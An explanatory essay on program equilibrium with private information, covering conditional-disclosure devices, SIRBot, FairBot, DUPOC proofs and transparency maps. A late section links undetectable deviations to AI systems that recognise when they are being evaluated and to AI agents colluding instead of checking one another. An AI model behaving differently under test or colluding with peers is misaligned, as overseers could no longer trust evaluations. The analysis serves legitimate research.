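A variant of the war game shows why the devices must withhold types from a deviator. Suppose country 1 would gain 0.15 by attacking country 2's weak point and lose 0.2 by attacking the wrong place. Country 1 still expects 0.5 from the agreement to give country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning, and 0.4 from war if it submits any other device. It still would not attack on a guess, but if country 2 had already disclosed its type, country 1 would know where to attack. It would then refuse the agreement, because refusing would be worth 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, more than the 0.5 it expects from agreeing.

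Incentive compatibility is unnecessary because a device cannot disclose a false type. If a weak country 2 submits the same device as a strong one would, the device still discloses that country 2 is weak, and country 1's device gives country 2 a weak country's share. Country 2 might prefer the strong country's share, but it cannot get it, because the agreed device discloses its true type and any other device triggers the punishment.

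One half of Proposition 1, that equilibrium payoffs are feasible, follows immediately because the devices determine the actions from the types and the signal. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove the other half by contradiction. Suppose an equilibrium gave agent j less than the floor requires. If j declined to commit itself, the other devices would respond with some policy τ. Whatever τ is, at least one type of j would have an action that earns more against it than the equilibrium does, because the payoffs miss the floor. That type would decline to commit itself and take this action, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

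This argument works only if the other devices cannot see which action an uncommitted agent will take. DiGiovanni and Clifton state this rule in a footnote. Suppose agent j and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and j wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever odds the opponent uses, j has a choice that earns at least 0 on average. But if the opponent's device could see j's choice, it could pick the opposite side, and j would lose 1 every time.

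The same game shows that Theorem 1 also requires the punishers to have a source of randomness that j cannot read. To hold j to 0, the opponent must choose between heads and tails at random. Under DiGiovanni and Clifton's definition, all devices read the same random signal, so j could submit a device that uses the signal to match the opponent's choice and win 1 every time. The proof does not account for this because it treats j's action as independent of the punishment's randomness. A punishment that involves no randomness, such as refusing to trade, does not have this problem.

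DiGiovanni and Clifton thank Caspar Oesterheld, whose work their computer programs build on, for finding an important error in an earlier version of one of their proofs. They revised the preprint three times between April and December 2022.

### What proof is worth in a sale

A sale shows how much the agents can gain when incentive compatibility no longer limits them. Suppose the seller's and the buyer's values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile sale took place, their combined gain would average 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that, without proof of the values, an outsider would have to pay a subsidy at least as large as that gain to make all these sales happen.

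Without a subsidy, the best plan allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. It yields 9/64, or about 84 per cent of the possible gain. A simple bargaining game, which Chatterjee and Samuelson studied, achieves this. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If the seller values the object at 0.3 and the buyer values it at 0.45, the seller asks for 0.45 and the buyer offers about 0.38, so they don't trade even though both could gain.

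Kang and Vondrák (2019) calculate in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* that even a fixed price of one half, which either side may decline, yields an expected gain of 1/8. They also prove that when both values come from the same distribution, whatever it is, the best fixed price is the mean and secures at least half of the possible gain. In such sales, proof of the values can therefore add at most the other half.

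Theorem 1 can be applied to this sale, although DiGiovanni and Clifton do not work through it themselves. Each side submits the device described earlier, which discloses its value to the agreed device, trades at the halfway price whenever the buyer's value is higher, and refuses to trade with any other device. A buyer with value v then buys from every seller whose value s is below v and gains half the difference each time. She expects

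∫₀ᵛ (v − s)/2 ds = v²/4.

By the same calculation, a seller with value c expects to gain (1 − c)²/4. Refusing to trade yields 0, so every type expects at least its floor. On average each side gains 1/12, and together they gain the full 1/6.

This agreement would fail if the devices had to rely on each side's unverified claim about its value. Against an honest seller, a buyer with value v who claimed a value of w would gain vw − 3w²/4 on average, which is highest when w is two thirds of v. A buyer with value 0.9 would gain about 0.20 on average if she were honest and 0.27 if she claimed 0.6.

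| | Chance of a sale | Average gain, both sides together | Expected by a buyer with value 0.5 | Expected by a buyer with value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of one half | 25% | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Best plan without proof | 28% | 0.141 | 0.031 | 0.281 |
| Conditional disclosure, halfway price | 50% | 0.167 | 0.063 | 0.25 |

Buyers with values above about 0.85 and sellers with values below about 0.15 do worse with the halfway price than with the best plan without proof. These types gain most from hiding how much they want to trade. A different pair of devices would avoid this. They could charge the price set by the bids in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game whenever those bids would have led to a sale, and the halfway price for all other worthwhile sales. Every type would then do at least as well as without proof, a buyer with value 1 would expect a gain of about 0.297, and the total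 gain would still be 1/6.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also apply their theorem to the two firms that compete for a prize and both pay their bids. In their agreement, the firm with the higher value v makes a token bid equal to the smaller of v³/2 and a tiny amount ε. Every type then gets at least the payoff it would expect if neither firm disclosed, so conditional disclosure can sustain the agreement. The agreement is slightly inefficient because the token bid is wasted.

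### Contracts that reveal types to everyone

*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) also studies commitments that respond to one another when players have private information. One of its examples is a tax law under which Pennsylvania exempts the residents of any state that has a reciprocal agreement with it. The law is hard to write down because a reciprocal agreement is defined in terms of itself, as one that exempts the residents of any state that has a reciprocal agreement.

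They resolve this by writing contracts in a formal language and giving every text a number, its Gödel code. A state starts with a template that has a blank, x. The template exempts the other state if that state's law has the code of the text produced by filling the blank in template number x with x. The state then fills the blank with the template's own number, so the text described is the finished law itself. The law therefore exempts any state whose law has the same code, without containing a copy of itself.

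In an earlier working paper of the same title, Peters and Szentes (2009) explain what happens when players have private information. A contract commits a player to a set of actions, and the player chooses from this set after seeing all the contracts. Different types can offer different contracts, so one player's action can depend on another's type. But a contract that reveals a player's type to partners also reveals it to anyone who breaks the agreement. The equilibrium outcomes must therefore satisfy two constraints:

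- No type gains by offering the contract of another type of the same player.
- No player gains by offering a contract outside the agreement, even one that reacts to what the other contracts reveal.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say this unconditional disclosure is why the contracts support fewer payoffs than the devices they propose. But the contracts also differ from those devices in that they do not prove a player's type. A contract is evidence of a player's type only if other types would rather not offer it. Changing who sees the contracts would therefore not be enough to reach the full 1/6 in the sale. By the revelation principle, no agreement that relies on the two sides to reveal their values honestly can yield more than 9/64.

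Peters and Szentes are more careful than DiGiovanni and Clifton about which commitments are available. They object to models that choose the set of contracts to suit the desired outcome, and they allow any contract that their language can express. This lets them prove that some outcomes cannot be achieved. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, note that Forges, by contrast, restricts the available contracts to avoid an infinite regress. DiGiovanni and Clifton state Theorem 1 for any commitment game, but the set of devices must include the agreed ones, and for Proposition 1 it must let agents decline to commit.

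DiGiovanni and Clifton compare what commitments can achieve with different kinds of disclosure. For each kind, this table gives a condition that is enough to make a payoff an equilibrium payoff if it is also feasible and interim individually rational:

| | Agents can disclose only their whole type | Agents can disclose part of their type |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional disclosure** | No further condition | No further condition |
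| **Unconditional disclosure** | Full unraveling, or incentive compatibility | Full unraveling, or incentive compatibility after partial unraveling |

With conditional disclosure, being able to disclose only part of their type does not let agents reach any new payoffs, because an agent loses nothing by disclosing its whole type to others whose commitment devices already bind them to the agreement.

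### What the result assumes

Agents use a **common prior** to work out what they can expect from the agreement and from the punishment. If their priors differ, they may disagree about whether an agreement meets the floor. Differing priors do not matter in the sale, because nobody trades at a loss at the halfway price, whatever the other side's value. The best plan without proof is more fragile because, as Kang and Vondrák point out, it requires each side to have correct beliefs about the other, including about the other's beliefs.

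Different priors can still prevent an agreement in other games. Suppose two countries have shown each other everything they know about their armies but interpret the evidence differently, so that each is 70 per cent sure of winning a war. If each side's losses from war would be worth 0.1 of the territory, each country will demand at least 0.6 of it. No division can satisfy both, and neither country has anything left to disclose that could change this.

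DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that every agent can prove its exact type. A seller might prove his costs with audited accounts, but a buyer may find it harder to prove how much she wants something.

If the seller in the uniform example can prove his value but the buyer cannot prove hers, every worthwhile sale is still possible. The seller's device can prove his value and offer the object at that price, which gives the buyer no reason to misstate her value. But the buyer then receives the entire gain. No other efficient plan would leave the seller anything, because a buyer with value v will be honest only if she expects to gain at least v²/2. Averaged over all buyers, that comes to 1/6, which is the whole gain from trade, so the seller would be equally well off if he refused to take part.

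The theorem also makes no exception for an honest agent that cannot prove its type. The agreed device must disclose its agent's type, so such an agent has to submit a different device, and the others punish it as they would a cheat.

A buyer's device must bind her to both the agreed price and the punishment for a seller who submits the wrong device. A buyer with value 0.9 who learns that the seller's value is 0.1 owes him 0.5 under the agreement, but she now knows that he would have accepted far less. If the seller submits the wrong device, she might still gain by bargaining with him, and if he expects her to do so, the threat of punishment will not deter him. Peters and Szentes assume a legal system that offers redress when someone fails to carry out a contract.

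The devices also govern only one game. If the buyer and seller meet again the following month with the same values and no devices, the buyer will still know that the seller's value is 0.1 and can offer barely more than that. A seller who expects further dealings may therefore lose more by disclosing than the model shows, unless the devices also bind the buyer in later sales.

A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from deviating alone, and DiGiovanni and Clifton let their devices respond in any way if two or more agents deviate. Suppose three agents can divide 3 units by majority vote and agree to take 1 each. If one deviates, the other two can vote to share everything between themselves, so no agent gains by deviating alone. But any two could submit devices that exclude the third and get 1.5 each.

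Agents that punish a deviator learn one another's types, and one of them might also collude with the deviator by telling it what it has learned. This cannot happen in the model because a device can disclose only its own agent's type, but an actual system would have to prevent it.

**Agreement on which devices to use.** Theorem 1 shows that an equilibrium exists, but not that agents will choose it. The sale has an equilibrium for every fixed split of the gains, and another in which neither side's device ever trades. If the buyer submits a device that gives her three quarters of the gains and the seller submits one that splits them equally, each device treats the other as a deviation, so neither discloses anything and no sale takes place. The same happens if both sides want an equal split but submit devices with labels that the other does not recognise, even if those devices would have behaved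 exactly as agreed.

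## Can computer programs carry out conditional disclosure?

The devices in DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem recognise one another by label, and Tennenholtz's program compares texts, so neither cooperates with a partner that would behave the same but is written differently. Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules are equivalent, but their texts differ, so the programs defect against each other. Programmers who can talk beforehand could agree on a text, but companies that write complicated agents separately, perhaps years apart, probably could not. They would need programs that respond to a partner's behaviour, however its code is written.

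### Simulating the other program

A program could simply run the other player's program and copy what it does. But if both players submit such a program, each simulates the other without end. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld solves this problem with a small element of chance. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, ε-GroundedFairBot, has two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate.
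2. Otherwise, run the other player's program against this one and do what it does.

When two copies meet, each may simulate the other, which may simulate the first again, and so on. At every step the chain ends with probability ε, so it eventually ends, after about 1/ε steps on average (20 if ε is 0.05). The last copy in the chain cooperates, the copy that simulated it does the same, and so on back up the chain until both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

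With the payoffs used earlier, a program that always defects against ε-GroundedFairBot earns 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. This is less than the 2 from joint cooperation if ε is below one half. Defecting only some of the time does not help either, because ε-GroundedFairBot then defects almost as often.

The program responds the same way to any two partners that behave alike, so an extra space in a partner's code makes no difference. It also doesn't need to analyse the partner's code, so it can face a large neural network that nobody can interpret. One drawback is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3. Oesterheld thinks this is hard to fix and may not always be a mistake, because a strategic opponent might sometimes submit an unconditional cooperator and otherwise submit a program that tests how others treat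 unconditional cooperators.

### Adding private information

Two further problems arise when agents have private information. First, an agent cannot cooperate without knowing the other side's information. In the sale, a program that is supposed to trade at the halfway price needs both values to calculate it, so even unconditional cooperation has to wait until the other side discloses its value.

Second, the program has to run more than one simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that if a program simulates two opponents with probability 1 − ε, and every simulation makes its own random choice, the simulations multiply faster than they end. For small ε, the whole process halts with a probability of at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 at ε = 0.1. With private information, the same difficulty arises between just two agents, because each has to find out both whether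 the other discloses and how it acts.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's program, ε-GroundedFairSIRBot ("SIR" stands for "strategic information revelation"), handles both problems. Other programs can run SIRBot, as I'll call it, in two ways. An *action call* returns SIRBot's action in the base game, and a *disclosure call* returns the list of agents that will learn its agent's type. Calls made by the agents themselves are at level 1, calls made by those calls are at level 2, and so on. A shared device draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each level, and every call can read the draws for its own level and the next.

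**Action call**

1. If the next level's draw is below ε, run a truncated version of each other agent's disclosure call, which stops as soon as it tries to run another program. If all of them disclose to everyone, play the target action. Otherwise, punish.
2. If the next level's draw is not below ε, run the others' disclosure calls in full. If any of them fails to disclose to everyone, punish.
3. If this level's own draw is below ε, play the target action.
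4. Otherwise, run the others' action calls. Play the target action if they all play theirs, and punish if they do not.

**Disclosure call**

1. If this level's draw is below ε, disclose to everyone.
2. Otherwise, run the others' disclosure and action calls. If they all disclose to everyone and play their target actions, disclose to everyone.
3. Otherwise, disclose only to agents that disclose in return and join in the punishment. If the next level's draw is below ε, disclosing in return is enough.

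Suppose a buyer and a seller both use SIRBot with ε = 0.1, and the first four draws are 0.6, 0.4, 0.03 and 0.08. The buyer's action call first runs the seller's disclosure call at level 2, which runs the buyer's disclosure and action calls at level 3. The level 3 disclosure call discloses at once because the third draw is below 0.1. The fourth draw is also below 0.1, so the level 3 action call runs the seller's truncated disclosure call, which discloses at once, and then plays the target action. The seller's disclosure call at level 2 therefore discloses too. The buyer's program then runs the seller's action call at level 2, which plays the target action after one more truncated call. The buyer's program now has the seller's value and the result that he will trade on the agreed terms, so it trades at the halfway price. The process takes seven calls in total.

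The buyer's program would refuse to trade if the seller's program kept the seller's value secret or held out for a better price, except in the rare cases when a low random draw makes the buyer's program cooperate before checking.

The truncated calls solve the problem of blind cooperation. If the next level's draw is below ε, a copy of SIRBot at that level discloses immediately, so a truncated call is enough to learn its agent's type. But truncated calls also make SIRBot somewhat less robust. They cut off a partner whose program runs its own check before disclosing, and SIRBot punishes that partner even though it would have cooperated. This can happen between programs that differ only in ε. If the buyer's ε is 0.1, the seller's is 0.05 and the second draw is 0.07, the buyer's program allows only a truncated call. The seller's program starts checking instead of disclosing immediately, so the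 buyer refuses to trade.

The last rule for disclosure matters when there are three or more agents. Suppose A and B both find that C has deviated. Neither then plays its target action, so if each disclosed only to agents that play theirs, A and B would hide their types from each other. The rule lets them share the information they need to punish C as harshly as possible.

All calls at one level share a draw, so either every copy of SIRBot at that level cooperates unconditionally or none does. Two successive draws below ε then end every branch of the process at the same time. But the programs must not be able to tell which level they are on. Otherwise, a seller's program could agree to the halfway price at level 2 and below, where the buyer's program checks it, and demand a higher price at level 1, where its action counts. The device that supplies the draws must therefore track the level without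 revealing it.

### What the guarantee costs

DiGiovanni and Clifton's Theorem 2 states that SIRBot can carry out any agreement whose payoffs are feasible and interim individually rational. If all agents submit it, they play the target actions with certainty. An agent that submits a different program instead can expect to gain at most

δ = u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where u is the highest payoff that any agent can get in the base game. The other program must halt whenever the programs it runs halt. Since some gain from deviating remains possible, this is an approximate equilibrium, whereas the abstract devices form an exact one. The term (1 − ε)² is the probability that neither of the first two draws is below ε, in which case SIRBot punishes a deviator.

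A smaller ε leaves less to gain from deviating but makes the program run longer. Oesterheld's program needs one lucky draw to stop, whereas the proof of Theorem 2 waits for two in a row, which takes (1 + ε)/ε² levels on average. These figures are arithmetic from the two formulas, with u = 1, and not measurements of a running program:

| ε | Largest gain from deviating, δ | Average levels, SIRBot | Average levels, ε-GroundedFairBot |
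|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.235 | 110 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.108 | 420 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 10,100 | 100 |

SIRBot's true averages are slightly lower because its first action call also ends immediately if the second draw is below ε. For small ε, halving the possible gain roughly quadruples the number of levels.

In the sale where both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest payoff is 1, which goes to a buyer with value 1 who gets the object for nothing. At ε = 0.1, a cheat could gain up to 0.235 under the theorem's bound, more than the two sides' combined average gain of 0.167. The real gain may be much smaller, because the bound is calculated as if a cheat who escapes punishment collects the highest payoff in the game. But the theorem is reassuring in this sale only when ε is around 0.01 or less.

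Theorem 2 also limits only what the cheat gains, and the victim may lose more than that. With probability ε, SIRBot discloses its agent's type whatever the other programs do. In the war game, this would expose country 2's weak point, and country 2 would lose three times as much from the resulting attack as country 1 gained. If ε is 0.01, the risk in a single encounter is small, but an opponent that could submit programs repeatedly would have a 63 per cent chance of learning the secret within 100 attempts.

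A run can involve far more calls than levels. Between two agents, each call can make two more, so the number of calls can double at every level. A single low draw cuts off some branches, but cancels only about three doublings. At ε = 0.1, a run of 110 levels contains about nine such draws, which leaves some 80 doublings, or roughly 10²⁴ calls. The average number of calls is infinite for any ε below one half. There are 2ᵏ⁻¹ calls at level k if none of the first k draws is below ε, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, and the product of these two numbers grows without limit. SIRBot is certain to halt, but it would take too long to run on any real computer.

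But most of these calls are repeats. All calls to the same program at the same level have the same inputs and use the same random draws, so they return the same result. With two agents, there are only four different results per level, apart from the truncated calls. A computer that stored these results would need to run about 440 calls at ε = 0.1 and about 40,000 at ε = 0.01. That is easy for small programs but takes a lot of compute if every call runs a large neural network.

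*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) proves that storing results works for the programs it introduces. These also have an infinite expected running time when ε is small, but storage makes the expected time finite, growing only polynomially in 1/ε. The proof does not cover SIRBot, for which the store would have to sort results by level without revealing the level to the programs. The device that supplies the draws could hold the store. However, a partner's program that used private randomness could still return different results to identical calls, so the store would not be reliable for every partner.

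Another shortcut is to recognise the partner's program. Oesterheld suggests in the interview with Filan that a compiler (software that translates and optimises code) could detect that the partner is another ε-GroundedFairBot and skip the repeated simulations. Filan proposes checking for an exact copy first and simulating only if that check fails. This would let agents with matching code avoid almost all the computation, while agents with different code could still cooperate.

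The bound in Theorem 2 also depends on what one program can see of another. Cooper and colleagues note that DiGiovanni and Clifton let programs read the probabilities with which others randomise, whereas programs in Cooper and colleagues' own setting see only a sampled action. Suppose that a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 5 instead of 3, and that simulations reveal only sampled actions. A partner that defects a quarter of the time, choosing afresh in every call, makes SIRBot defect about a quarter of the time too, but independently of the partner's own defections. The partner then earns about 2.125 on average instead of 2, however small ε is. It could do the same without private randomness by defecting whenever the shared draw for its own level falls in a certain range, because the next level has a new draw. Theorem 2 therefore seems to need a rule that excludes such programs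 or exposes their probabilities.

### Which agreements simulation can sustain

Cooper and colleagues ask how much of Tennenholtz's folk theorem still holds when programs can only simulate one another. Their programs treat the simulations as rounds of an imaginary repeated game. Each program uses a list of random numbers to determine which round it is in, then simulates all players in every earlier round by passing on the same list with its first entries removed. The process ends because the simulated programs are always in earlier rounds. These programs cannot determine how many rounds come after them. This method serves the same purpose as DiGiovanni and Clifton's device, but nothing has to track the level of each call.

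These programs can also take the whole history of play into account. In one example, player 1 has to punish whichever of two other players defected first. A program that sees only one earlier round may see player 2 defect but be unable to tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3. SIRBot can respond to its partners only by playing the target action or by punishing.

If all programs receive the same random numbers, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its punishment level. If each program has its own random numbers, some of these agreements fail, as in an example about three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects usually gets 14. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

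Suppose pirate 1's program defects three quarters of the time and uses the same random number in all the simulated rounds. The other two programs then detect the defection at most three quarters of the time, and each does so independently of whether pirate 1 is defecting in the real game. Often only one of them hires the lawyer, which has no effect. Pirate 1 earns at least 10.65 on average, more than the 10 from cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no programs of this kind can make full cooperation an equilibrium in this game.

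The programs may not need a trusted source of shared randomness. Each player could put a random string of bits in their program, and the programs could combine the strings, much as the devices of Kalai and colleagues combine two numbers to toss a fair coin. But finite strings allow only a limited number of rounds, and a program that could detect the last round could defect safely. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be hard to exploit when the strings are long, but leave the question open.

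### Proving instead of simulating

Another way to respond to behaviour is to prove facts about the other program's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes the first published program of this kind, now usually called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of opponent cooperation"). DUPOC searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

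Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, although it might seem that they would get stuck in the same endless loop as two programs that simulate each other, since each has to prove something about the other's search for a proof. They avoid the loop because of Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that DUPOC cooperates with its copy. If P is provable, DUPOC's search will find the proof and DUPOC will cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication because it follows directly from DUPOC's code. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

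The argument also works for defection. Two programs that each defect if they can prove that the other will defect, and cooperate otherwise, end up defecting. The programmer therefore has to choose the right statement for the program to try to prove.

No program can implement DUPOC as described, because no algorithm can decide whether any given statement has a proof, however long. Oesterheld (2022) explains in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that Critch (2019) solved this with a version that checks only proofs up to a fixed length and still cooperates with itself. The two players' length limits must be large enough for this, but they need not be the same.

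Oesterheld also shows that DUPOC and ε-GroundedFairBot cooperate. ε-GroundedFairBot cooperates for certain if DUPOC does, and DUPOC cooperates if it can prove that ε-GroundedFairBot will. Together, these conditions give a statement to which Löb's theorem applies. Programmers who choose different methods can therefore still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against both.

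Proof can be faster than simulation because, as Filan points out, the time it takes depends on the length of the proof, while a simulation takes longer the smaller ε is. But Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas a simulation only has to run it. Oesterheld regards the proofs partly as a metaphor for agents that have good reasons for their beliefs about one another.

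DiGiovanni and Clifton, who take the simulation-based approach, describe their work as the first study of program equilibrium under private information. The programs of Cooper and colleagues play games in which everyone knows the payoffs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the theory of programs with bounded proof searches in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but its games also have no private types.

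An extension of the proof-based approach could let the buyer's program check the seller's code without needing his value. When the buyer's program simulates the seller's, the seller's program has to run with his real value, so someone must stop the buyer from reading that value during the run. A proof could instead show that, whatever the seller's value, his program discloses it truthfully to the buyer's program and then trades at the halfway price. It is not yet clear whether Löb's theorem would make two such programs cooperate, or whether the proofs would be short enough to find.

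## How much of its policy must an agent reveal?

An agent in a program equilibrium must reveal its code, but conditional disclosure requires its type to stay hidden until the other agent meets its conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that if the code contains the type, the other agent may read it there. SIRBot's disclosure call would then protect nothing, because the other agent would already know the type.

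The harm from revealing private information in a program's code depends on what the reader can do without the other side's consent. Suppose a seller's program contains his value, 30, and trades only at the halfway price. A buyer's program that reads this and offers 31 gets no trade, so knowing the value doesn't help the buyer in this sale, although he could use it in later dealings. In the war game, country 1 can attack without country 2's consent. If country 2's code contains the location of the weak point and country 1 can read it, country 1 is in the same position as after an unconditional disclosure, and may do better to refuse the agreement and attack.

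DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two designs. In one, copies of the agents inspect each other's full code inside a secure box. The other is modular: an agent reveals the code that governs its strategy but not the code that holds its private information. This raises the question of what an agent may put in the hidden module.

### Fixed secrets and chosen strategies

The seller's value is a type, meaning that chance fixed it before the game and nothing he submits can change it. The buyer can therefore use the prior to weigh the possible values, and the folk theorem already allows for her uncertainty about which is true.

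The seller chooses his rule for how to act as part of his strategy. The prior doesn't cover this rule, because he will pick whichever one earns him the most given what the buyer can see. For example, the closed module could make the program hold out for 59 whenever the buyer proves a value of 60, while the open part looks exactly like that of an honest seller's program.

Separating data from code does not stop a closed module from controlling the seller's action. Suppose the open part of the seller's program takes a "cost adjustment" from the closed module and adds it to the price. The adjustment is only a number, but if the seller can set it freely, he can charge whatever he likes. Preventing this would require the seller to prove that the number is correct, or the open part to limit its effect. The buyer therefore needs to know how the closed module can affect the seller's action, though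 not necessarily what it contains.

### Programs that act on beliefs

Duclaux and colleagues offer a way to study the cases between full openness and complete secrecy. Two agents choose programs from the same finite set. Each program receives a belief about the other program instead of the other program's code. This belief is a probability distribution over the set, determined by a *transparency map* τ. If the opponent submits program π, the agent's program receives the belief τ(π).

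With full transparency, τ(π) assigns probability 1 to program π, and the game is the same as Tennenholtz's. With no transparency, τ gives the same belief whatever the opponent submits. A program then has nothing to respond to, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game. Intermediate cases include those where an agent can only query the other as a black box, or knows only that both come from the same model family. Duclaux and colleagues treat τ as something a designer can control, because they worry that AI agents meant to check one another might collude instead.

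A program also needs a rule for acting on an uncertain belief. Duclaux and colleagues use a threshold with a *caution parameter* α between 0 and 1. Their version of DUPOC, the proof-based program described earlier, works as follows:

1. Consider each program to which the belief gives a positive probability.
2. Search for a proof that this program would cooperate with DUPOC.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the programs for which the search succeeds.
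4. Cooperate if the total is at least α, and defect otherwise.

With full transparency, no program can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only after proving that its actual opponent will cooperate. The threshold version loses this guarantee because, as Duclaux and colleagues note, the actual opponent may not be among the programs that passed the test. The proofs also assume that each program is certain it faces DUPOC, but the actual opponent may be uncertain when it acts.

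### When hidden changes destroy cooperation

Duclaux and colleagues prove that some partial transparency is no better than none. An agent has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program π it might submit, every belief μ it might receive and every action x, there is a substitute program ρ with two properties:

- The other agent receives the same belief about ρ as about π.
- ρ plays x when it receives μ.

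If both agents have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria of the program game are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. ("Pure" means that the agents do not randomise.) The proof is short:

1. Take an equilibrium in which the agents' programs play actions a₁ and a₂. Let x be agent 1's best reply to a₂ in the base game.
2. Agent 1 can replace its program with one that plays x but looks the same to agent 2.
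3. Agent 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays a₂. Agent 1 now earns u₁(x, a₂).
4. Agent 1 cannot gain by deviating from an equilibrium, so u₁(a₁, a₂) is at least u₁(x, a₂). Therefore a₁ was already a best reply to a₂.
5. The same argument applies to agent 2, so a₁ and a₂ form a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

Every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium of the program game under any transparency map, because the agents can submit programs that ignore their beliefs and always play the equilibrium actions. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore remains an equilibrium however transparent the agents are.

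In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Duclaux and colleagues use, a lone defector gets 3, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone cooperator gets −1. An agent that can switch to defection undetected gets 3 instead of 2 by doing so, so cooperation cannot last. Cooperation fails even if only one agent can deviate undetected. By the first four steps of the proof, that agent must defect in any pure equilibrium. The other agent would then get −1 by cooperating but can guarantee itself at least 0 by always defecting.

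An agent can deter defection without being certain to detect it. Halpern and Pass (2018) study "translucent" players, whose changes of strategy have some chance of becoming visible to others. Suppose an agent's switch to defection becomes visible with probability p, and the other agent then defects too. With the payoffs above, the deviator expects 3(1 − p), which is less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation if p is above one third. The required probability rises with the payoff from defecting alone. If that payoff were 20 instead of 3, p would have to be above 0.9.

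Black-box testing is a practical case of undetectable deviations. If one agent sees only how a second agent's program behaves on a set of test inputs, the second agent can change the program's behaviour on all other inputs without detection. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters such changes only if the program cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. They connect this to AI systems that can recognise when they are being evaluated. For the same reason, SIRBot's guarantee requires that programs cannot detect whether another program is simulating them.

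The theorem suggests that any part of an agent's program that can change its action must be visible to the other side or provably constrained, while the rest can stay hidden. This rule is an inference, since Duclaux and colleagues do not state it and their model has no private types. In the war game, country 2 needs to know that country 1 will hand over the agreed share and leave the weak point alone. It doesn't need to see how country 1 assesses its other rivals or plans its budget, provided the results of those calculations can't trigger an attack.

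An agent can prove a constraint on its policy instead of revealing the whole policy, but the constraint has to exclude the right actions. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) studies a leader who cannot commit to a particular action but can commit not to take certain sets of actions. Its results depend above all on the precise form of the commitment. If country 1 proved that it would never use its navy, it would give up a great deal, but country 2 would gain nothing if the attack could come by air.

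### How much transparency did eight programs need?

The theorem shows when too little transparency destroys cooperation, but not how much is enough. Duclaux and colleagues examined this with eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

- **CooperateBot** always cooperates.
- **DefectBot** always defects.
- **TitForTatBot** does what its opponent would do against CooperateBot.
- **DBot** does the opposite of what its opponent would do against DefectBot.
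- **OBot** cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot** defects if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent.
- **DUPOC** defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.
- **CUPOD** cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

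With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. The second contains a single equilibrium, in which each player submits CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both then cooperate with probability 11/18, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5. In the third, both always defect and get 0.

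DUPOC has a probability of at least 1/9 in every equilibrium with full cooperation. In one of them, each player submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DUPOC with probability 1/3. A player who switched to DefectBot would earn 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DUPOC, an average of 2. Full cooperation also earns 2, so the player gains nothing by switching. If DUPOC's probability in this mixture were any lower, switching would be profitable.

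Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of programs that meet at random, in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the average. All 1,000 populations started from random mixtures and ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DUPOC survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. These three always cooperate with one another, so none has an advantage over the others.

Partial transparency is modelled with beliefs that favour programs resembling the actual opponent. If the opponent is π, the belief gives program π′ a probability proportional to exp(−d(π, π′)/T), where d measures how much the two programs differ and T controls how blurred the signal is. With *behavioural* signals, d is the number of opponents against which the two programs act differently. With *syntactic* signals, d is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's.

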